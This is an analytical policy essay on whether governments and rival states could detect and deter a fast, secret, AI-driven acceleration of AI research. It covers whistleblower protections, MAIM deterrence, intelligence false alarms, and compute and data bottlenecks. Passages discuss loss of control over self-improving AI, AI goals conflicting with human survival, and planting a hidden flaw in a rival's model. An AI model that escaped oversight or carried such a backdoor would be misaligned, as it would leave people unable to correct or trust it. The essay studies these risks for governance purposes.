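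On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

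The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Either way, colleagues have reason to be more careful, because they could lose their jobs over a mistake with sensitive information if OpenAI is right, or over a conversation with an evaluator if the three are right. In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks.

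These cases are good evidence that many AI researchers will speak publicly about danger, but much weaker evidence that one of them would expose a hidden programme. The letter concerned risks that the companies discuss openly. An employee who revealed a secret project would be breaking a confidence, probably alone and without a chief executive signing alongside them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview and Model 2 for at least 30 days each before the public learned of them. No employee seems to have revealed either model early, though they may have seen no reason to.

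The public also hears only from employees who speak up, so it can't tell how many stay quiet. A researcher who resigns in protest can no longer see what happens next inside the company.

### Reaching someone who can act

SB 53 directs reports of catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee's report could therefore be legally protected but reach an office that doesn't know how to act on it.

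Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update, and directors see the reports at least every quarter, which is slow for an intelligence explosion that might be over in months. Anonymity would also offer little protection if only twenty people knew about a project, because the company could probably guess who had filed the report. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out.

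Employees could raise the alarm faster if they had a named contact in government who understood AI research and could reach a senior official the same day. The CAISI staff whom Fist and colleagues want to place inside companies could do this job, since employees would already know them. Employees should have at least two contacts in separate institutions, such as CAISI and a state attorney general's office, because one official could ignore a warning, and a government that wanted the project kept secret might do worse than ignore it.

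Secure channels are useful when an employee isn't yet sure whether there is anything to report. Gitau and colleagues describe Third Opinion, a service of the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. But the experts can't inspect a company, and if only a few people could have known the facts, a question detailed enough to get a useful answer might identify the person who asked it, even if it was encrypted.

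Evaluators such as METR may be the best audience for an employee's warning, because they can understand the evidence and may already have seen part of it in confidence. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists them among the people to whom an employee can safely report. Evaluators also lack protection if they report a developer they have tested. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress could also protect employees who speak to accredited evaluators.

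Companies could already promise in their contracts with evaluators that staff may answer questions about risk freely and without a manager present. A company might fear losing trade secrets this way, so evaluators would need to be bound to strict confidentiality, except when reporting to the authorities.

### Being believed

If an engineer announced online that the intelligence explosion had begun, most readers would probably take it for hype, because people in the industry often make dramatic predictions. Fist and colleagues, for example, quote Amodei's January 2026 forecast that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. A true leak could look much like a false one, and a company with something to hide could wait for people to lose interest.

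An official can do more with a claim narrow enough to check. An employee might report that the share of compute going to research agents rose from 10% to 40% in March, and say which log would show it. The official could then request the log and compare it with the company's last quarterly summary. Reporting this way is also safer for the employee, who doesn't have to copy files. But it works only if the official has the power to demand records and the expertise to interpret them, and LawAI thinks California's agencies still have to build that expertise. A second witness from another team would help, as would an evaluator who could judge whether the figures were unusual.

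Coxon's warning was general, but politicians took it seriously. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's report of 10 September that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of the resignation. But LaCasse thought Congress might have only a remote chance of passing any AI safety law before the November election. An official who already has the power to inspect a company could follow up a credible warning within days, but legislators may take longer to create that power than the whole software explosion would last.

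## Can states deter a rival whose progress they cannot see?

A foreign government can threaten to sabotage an American AI company's work, even though it can't inspect the company or protect its whistleblowers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

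According to the argument for deterrence, a country that alone had superintelligence might build weapons that defeated every rival, including those with nuclear arms. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Other countries would be in danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start the project.

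Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the deterrence argument into three claims and gives each a probability. China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70%). It would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States would back down to avoid a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The probabilities are one researcher's guesses, but they show how each step can be fairly convincing even though the full outcome is unlikely.

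### Why autonomous research is the red line

MAIM would allow most AI development. Its main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing all the research themselves. A software-only intelligence explosion might begin that way.

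A recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, roughly Fist and colleagues' estimate, and an American company starts to improve its models at ten times the usual pace. Three months later the company has made 30 months' progress and China has made three, so the lead has grown from eight months to 35. People would also have little oversight of the work, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a country's allies would then have good reason to fear a loss of control.

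The threats would escalate in steps. A government might begin by covertly sabotaging training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. It could then widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the government is willing to go further.

Almost every decision along the way depends on information about the rival.

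| Decision | What the government has to know | Why a software loop makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rival bidding for dominance? | How far ahead it is and how fast it is improving | Its best models may never leave the company |
| Has it crossed the red line? | How much of the research runs without people | The chips and the building look the same |
| Is it time to make a threat? | How long until sabotage would come too late | The pace itself keeps changing |
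| What should the threat target? | Which company and which data centres run the research | AI researchers may need only a small share of the chips |
| Has the rival backed down? | Whether the research stopped or moved | Agents can switch to another model or site |

The last row is easy to overlook. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, researchers made up most of the lost computing by running other models. If a foreign government had demanded the restriction, it might have believed the restriction had worked.

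### Four problems with watching a rival

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. He points out that they rely mainly on chips, compute and data centres, which are the easiest to watch but are weak proxies for progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much.

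Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for frontier models, and partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and Arnold quotes an article in The Cipher Brief that took their surprise as a sign that American intelligence had given no warning.

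R1 was an inexpensive model near the frontier, not past it, and one surprise doesn't prove that spies will always miss such advances. But American officials found out about R1 when DeepSeek chose to release it. If the company had kept the model for its own research, they might not have known about it for much longer.

Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than recursive self-improvement in AI would be. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, recalls that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for recursive self-improvement, so skeptical officials would have much more room for doubt.

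Arnold's second problem is speed. A company might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understood what was happening. The third is that development is dispersed across at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some at several sites. A foreign agency would have to watch them all because it couldn't know in advance which would start a recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

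Visibility could also be unequal. Arnold describes security at American labs as shockingly lax, while Chinese labs have close ties to a government that can watch its own people more freely. Outsiders can study the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but not the ones they keep private. China might therefore be able to detect and deter an American recursion without the United States being able to do the same to China.

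Finally, the spying that would solve these problems could cause a crisis. A stolen file that shows how fast a company is improving may also show how to copy its work, so the victim can't easily tell monitoring from theft. One defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, calls stealing a model "arguably" a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Each side also has a reason to tighten secrecy and spread false information that makes its progress look slower. Arnold notes that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War.

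### Where exactly is the line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI development.) Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. Abecassis thinks autonomous research makes a poor red line because AI takes over research gradually and any single step looks too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this problem "salami slicing" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

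The share of Anthropic's R&D done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, which fits this description because nobody could identify the day the company began doing something fundamentally different. A company could also have a few people approve its agents' decisions and then deny, more or less truthfully, that its research was fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws contain vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, but they think governments could start with a rough line and make it clearer through talks. If the talks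 failed, the rival would learn from small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define the line exactly, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can see a rival cross it. A government could be unsure whether a recursion had happened at all. If a cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, by contrast, both governments would know within minutes and would dispute only who did it and how serious it was.

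### Would there be time to respond?

MIRI also warns that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to detect and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. Chan and colleagues' model partly supports them, since even its fairly fast case takes about 17 months for nine doublings of software quality. Delaney adds that a middling pace may suit deterrence best, because a slower recursion might never produce a decisive lead and a faster one could be over before China noticed.

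But a rival government can't use the months before it notices the recursion. If a recursion takes a year, spies need three months to pick up the change, and analysts need another three to be confident about it, the government has six months left for threats, negotiation and sabotage. If the recursion takes six months, the government has no time left. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic even with the company's help, so three months of analysis isn't a pessimistic assumption. The reply therefore answers the fear of a recursion that lasts days or weeks, but for one that lasts a few months, it works only if the government already has good sources inside the right company.

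As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if autonomous research turns out to be too close to superintelligence, governments could set earlier red lines with wider safety margins, using the inspections that MAIM is supposed to encourage. MIRI would draw the line much earlier by forbidding the advanced chip factories or the concentrations of compute that frontier AI requires. Outsiders could monitor such a ban far more easily, and it would limit how many AI researchers a later software loop could run, but it would also give up or delay much of the benefit of advanced AI. The ban would have to cover existing large data centres, or a company could still start the loop on the chips inside them.

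### How often would an alarm be wrong?

A government could miss a real recursion or see one that wasn't there. Arnold imagines American analysts who watch China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

The following numbers are invented, but they show why the second mistake could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular company is running a recursion this year. The intelligence agency watching it has a 70% chance of detecting a real recursion and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if there is none. The chance that an alarm is right is

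(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 27%

Of 1,000 such companies, 50 would be running a recursion, and the agency would catch 35 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms about the other 950. So nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, even though it judged 89% of the companies correctly.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The agency detects 95% of real cases | 33% |
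| The chance of a recursion is 20% | 64% |
| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 72% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 1% | 79% |

Detecting more of the real cases would hardly help. Reducing false alarms or adding a second source would help much more, but two sources are rarely independent when both might have seen the same boastful memo or planted document. Watching more companies raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agency watched twelve companies and none had recursion, it would still have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

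A government might still act on such a poor alarm. If sabotage always works and is equally bad for the government whether or not the alarm is right, attacking is the better choice on average whenever a missed recursion would be more than 3.7 times as bad as the attack. A government that feared for its survival could easily think it was. It would probably start with a cyberattack, which is less harmful than a missile strike, and it could stop if it learned the alarm was false.

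Deterrence can still work with the same numbers. Starting a recursion raises a company's chance of setting off an alarm from 10% to 70%, so its government has a strong reason to hold it back. If the false-alarm rate rose to 50%, starting one would add only 20 percentage points to that chance. Bad intelligence therefore leads to attacks on the innocent and also leaves a rival with less to gain from restraint.

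### Damaging data centres is the easier part

The case for MAIM is stronger on whether states could do serious damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. A software-only explosion doesn't change this, because an enemy knows where most of the installed chips are.

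A software-only intelligence explosion would weaken another threat on Hendrycks and Khoja's list, blocking the supply of AI chips. They say powerful states could do this for months or years, but it would affect a company running a software loop on installed chips only when the company wanted to expand or replace them.

Critics doubt that even a direct attack would set a rival back enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection from a 2025 essay he wrote with Rehman and Karl Mueller, who like Mazarr worked at RAND. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run has been corrupted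 can return to an earlier saved version. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

Destroying most of a company's chips would, like a cap on compute, slow the feedback loop, but progress would still accelerate. If the company had saved its models and new methods elsewhere, it could restart the research on whatever chips survived.

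Delay can still be valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments have something more reliable, and a delay of six months might let a rival catch up. Delaney describes a subtler form of sabotage, in which China plants a hidden flaw in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then be unwilling to trust the model with military work. The bluff requires much less knowledge of the rival's progress than a well-timed strike does.

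A state that can attack may still be unwilling to. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept some risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation. They may also expect to catch up or steal the model, and so see no need to attack.

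The RAND group also argues that a country has little reason to halt its AI programme to avoid an attack, since it would lose about as much by halting as by being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still be useful. The country would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose slower but less provocative methods if rivals made their worst threats conditional on a recursion. This only partly answers the objection, because it explains how threats could slow a determined rival but not why they would stop one.

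Their answer to another objection is stronger. Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage is hard to trace and that a country might be unable to hit back, both serious problems for nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. A company that expects to lose its training run has a reason to stop even if it never learns who attacked.

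The comparison with American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme looks less encouraging now than in September 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reported in November that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate had not yet succeeded. Iran is also far weaker than either country that MAIM mainly concerns.

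### The temptation to strike first

In nuclear deterrence, a country that strikes first and fails to destroy the other side's weapons can expect ruin in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let V be what a country gains from a successful first strike, π the chance that it succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails and I the cost of the strike. The strike is worthwhile only if

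V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for a prize of only about 12, while a strike with a 10% chance requires a prize of 910. Nuclear peace depends on keeping π, the chance of success, small, which countries do by hiding missiles in submarines and elsewhere.

The paper argues that a race to highly capable AI has no such brake, because the loser couldn't retaliate against a winner that dominated it in every field. A country that feared losing would have to act before the race ended. This argument assumes total dominance, which several of MAIM's critics reject. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Governments that believed this would have much less reason to panic over a rival's progress.

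Poor visibility strengthens the temptation to attack first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so decides to attack first. The RAND group warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so MAIM might encourage countries to hurry.

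Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers belong to any race for superintelligence. Governments would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, the proposal improves a bad situation by adding agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and eventually inspections. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but it doesn't show that a public doctrine of sabotage reduces it. The doctrine could even increase it, because a company that expects an attack as soon as a rival discovers its automated research has a strong reason to hide that research.

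Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to keep their projects visible and vulnerable, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. This conflicts with the need to keep models safe from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if companies became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Rivals would lose these milder options and could only threaten missile attacks, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

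### Can threats lead to inspections?

Hendrycks and Khoja's last main reply is that deterrence could lead to cooperation. Governments won't hurry to build verification tools without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage might give them one. A country that wants to avoid a mistaken attack would let inspectors confirm that it hadn't crossed the line. Once inspections worked, they could gradually replace spying.

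MIRI calls deterrence circular when a state cannot see its rival's progress. The state must be able to tell whether the rival has crossed a red line before it can credibly threaten to enforce it, but it would need to make that threat to get the inspections that would let it tell. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI unless the rival allows inspections. MIRI describes that as unprecedented, and the rival would probably see it as blackmail.

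A less violent option is to treat a country's refusal of inspections as evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country which shields its AI projects, rejects inspections and carries on after warnings will have confirmed its hostile intentions. Outsiders can observe a refusal, whereas they can't observe a recursion. But a country might also refuse because it fears that the inspectors will steal its models. In the earlier illustration, treating refusal as an alarm would catch more real cases but also raise many more false alarms.

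More openness can also be risky. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier models of AI races in which developers who knew too much about a rival's progress spent less on safety. It might be better for inspectors to report only whether a country has crossed an agreed threshold, not how close it is.

### Alternatives, and what governments said in 2026

Mazarr would reverse MAIM's approach by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposed a similar emphasis on resilience. These plans would work better than MAIM when intelligence about a rival is poor, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough doesn't have to act on every alarm. But Mazarr assumes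 that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, and allows that a single sharp threshold could change the assessment. A software-only explosion might produce such a threshold. Hiding and dispersing data centres, which Mazarr also recommends, would make the explosion harder to notice.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could instead convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States may soon become too strong to punish, or may change its leaders. But Patell and Guest think a rival that isn't sure the United States can gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse one, needs less reassurance to refrain from a preventive war. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further and argue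 that restraint in frontier development itself is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

Neither government appears to have adopted MAIM, and Mazarr found little sign early in the year that either feared a sudden strategic defeat. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that the essay put social stability first and cyber threats second and didn't mention human extinction.

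The tone changed somewhat in November. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with people's and that threatens human survival. A few days later, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes both events and adds that the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slower development and may not represent a change in policy. China's account of the meeting gave few details, so it isn't clear whether the guardrails concern automated research.

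Companies in both countries discuss that research in public. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. A government therefore hardly needs spies to learn that its rival's companies intend to approach MAIM's red line, but it does need them to find out when one of those companies reaches it.

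## Why might the process stay visible or slow enough to govern?

A government that can't see inside a rival's companies might still cope if automated research accelerated gradually, or if the companies had their own reasons to keep it in public view. Either could happen without the other. A company could run a slow feedback loop in secret for years, or announce every advance while its models improved faster than any legislature could respond. Slow progress would give outsiders more time to act once they knew about it, but wouldn't help them discover it.

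Even researchers who take a software explosion seriously mostly expect it to last months or years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a scenario in which AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but Forethought's median guess is that software would at first improve only about eight times as fast. It estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress within one year, and about a 40% chance within four months. For at least ten years' progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and about 10% within four months.

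These estimates assume that nobody stops the research to check it for safety and that extra researchers can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips.

### The limit on experiments

AI researchers could quickly come up with many new training methods, but they would still need chips to find out which ones work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company with many researchers and few chips can compensate by running fewer, better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips caps the pace of progress, however many researchers the company adds.

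Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling from a standard formula. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today and given equal weight. The pace of progress is then

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour L grows. If K stays at 1, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

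| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Fastest possible pace | Most progress between two quarterly reports, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 6 months |
| About 0.7 | −0.4 | 6 times | 18 months |
| About 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 8 years |
| About 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times | 25 years |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No ceiling | No limit |

So a bottleneck could prevent an explosion and still leave officials with a year and a half of progress to absorb every three months.

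Researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, which may not resemble AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ per cent.

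The first version of the model treats compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper over the period, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if compute could easily substitute for staff.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

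The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions under the two versions. The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If experiments do have to grow, better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the frontier training runs more efficient by the same proportion. Statistical noise is a smaller problem, because each estimate lies more than two standard errors from 1, even after Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data.

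The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They also filled gaps in the wage data with figures from job adverts and salary websites.

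Forethought had already replied to the argument about near-frontier experiments. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments, or find improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools around a model. Economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers to a firm, not of making its workers smarter.

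This is decent evidence against a σ of zero, but Forethought still thinks a ceiling is plausible. Its best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At those values, the ceiling would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply a company's effective training compute (its compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 100,000 within a year.

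Another reason for doubt, from a later Forethought paper, is that some algorithms work better only when developers also train larger models, so progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which would put all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

One sign that this bottleneck was weakening would be tiny experiments reliably predicting what works in the largest training runs. A more direct sign would be a company moving chips from experiments to running AI researchers without its progress slowing. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which would let officials see such a shift.

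### Three-month training runs

A company could discover better methods every day and still wait about three months for a new leading model that uses them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that this wait would delay an explosion but not prevent it. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, so training runs get shorter as research speeds up.

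If companies shorten their runs gradually, acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The delay is much greater if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. The table shows how long software takes to improve without limit in Forethought's simple model, starting from a pace roughly ten times today's. (A real company would reach some other limit first.)

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
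|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely as long as training takes three months. Officials would receive about three quarterly reports in ten months, but a 1.3-month explosion could begin and end between two reports.

But companies can avoid retraining by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go. Using these methods instead of retraining would also remove one of the few physical signs of the loop, because power meters are best at detecting large training runs.

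Outsiders could rely less on this delay once leading training runs took less than a month, or if one model kept improving steeply without being replaced. Companies can report the length of a run fairly easily, and doing so reveals little about their methods.

### Tasks that still need people

People might remain necessary for choosing research questions or judging surprising results long after AI can do everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which automation can still produce explosive growth if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

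The evidence on AI's ability to do open-ended research is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that chose its own ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less demanding than the main conference. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected papers by frontier agents. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks.

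This bottleneck would help outsiders because the people still doing the work would slow progress and could report what was happening. But the bottleneck could disappear quickly. Going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the maximum speed, and a company might make that jump with a single new model.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly. If the main conferences began accepting the agents' papers through blind review, people would probably no longer be slowing much of the research. A company might reach that point earlier with an internal model, so officials would also need to know who chooses its projects.

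### Scarce data

AI companies have improved their models partly by training them on more text and on demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also have little to teach a model that is better than they are.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, but expects it to be less of a problem once that research is automated. One way software improves is by reaching the same ability with less data. A company that wants better AI researchers can also watch its own agents at work, find their mistakes and build exercises to correct them.

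Forethought expects two delays. First, once models are better than people, AI systems will have to create better training material from scratch. Second, they will invent techniques that no human has written about. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and examples, but a new method would come with none. AI systems might therefore use their own inventions less well than human ones until they had produced enough practice material.

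Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. It assumes that they would make every step harder by about the same proportion, so each step could still be quicker than the last. If every new technique instead needed much more practice material than the one before, the delays would grow and the feedback loop could die out.

Some evidence of whether AI progress still depends on human data would come from outside the AI companies, because they buy demonstrations and exercises from specialist firms. OpenAI has also reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to copy. If orders for such work collapsed while models kept improving, human data would probably no longer be limiting progress. Cost cutting could explain the fall in orders but not the continued improvement.

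Training AI to do most other jobs would require new real-world data. Forethought estimates that a thousand people recording their work for four months could supply about 300 years of experience in one occupation. Collecting such data from thousands of employers would be hard to hide, but a company wouldn't need to start until after the software explosion.

### Commercial reasons to stay in public view

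A company that makes money from AI has several incentives to let people see its progress. Most of these incentives operate over years and could fail during an explosion that lasts months.

| Reason to expect visibility | Why it might not last | What would show it had stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Need for revenue and capital | The company already has its chips and may have enough cash for a year | It stops selling its best models but keeps its data centres busy |
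| Value of user data | AI research generates much of its own data | Internal models keep getting better at research without customers |
| Competition | The lead may become worth more than sales | Its releases become rare or weak while its rivals' continue |
| Staff moving between companies | AI systems make most of the discoveries | New recruits can no longer explain a rival's methods |
| Leaks | Few people know the whole picture | An important system comes to light only after long use |
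| The habit of announcing progress | Announcements are voluntary | The company drops a figure it used to publish |

Investors are one of the stronger pressures on a company to keep its progress visible. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 but a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, nine times its value when it listed in January. Shareholders who pay about 600 times annual revenue are betting on future progress, and a company that stopped disclosing its results might lose them. But it could show them privately to a few large investors, or raise the money before the feedback loop began.

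User data matters less for this loop than for most AI products. A company needs customer data to learn what accountants or nurses want from AI, but its own staff and agents provide plenty of examples of AI research. Forethought also notes that suppliers already win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Competition has so far produced a steady stream of releases. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released five successive leading models between November 2025 and April 2026, never more than eight weeks apart. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models that scored within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's general index. A developer that released nothing for four months would have looked unusual.

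Even so, if progress were ten times faster, an ordinary eight-week gap between releases would cover about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. A company could also keep to its usual schedule while holding back its largest improvements.

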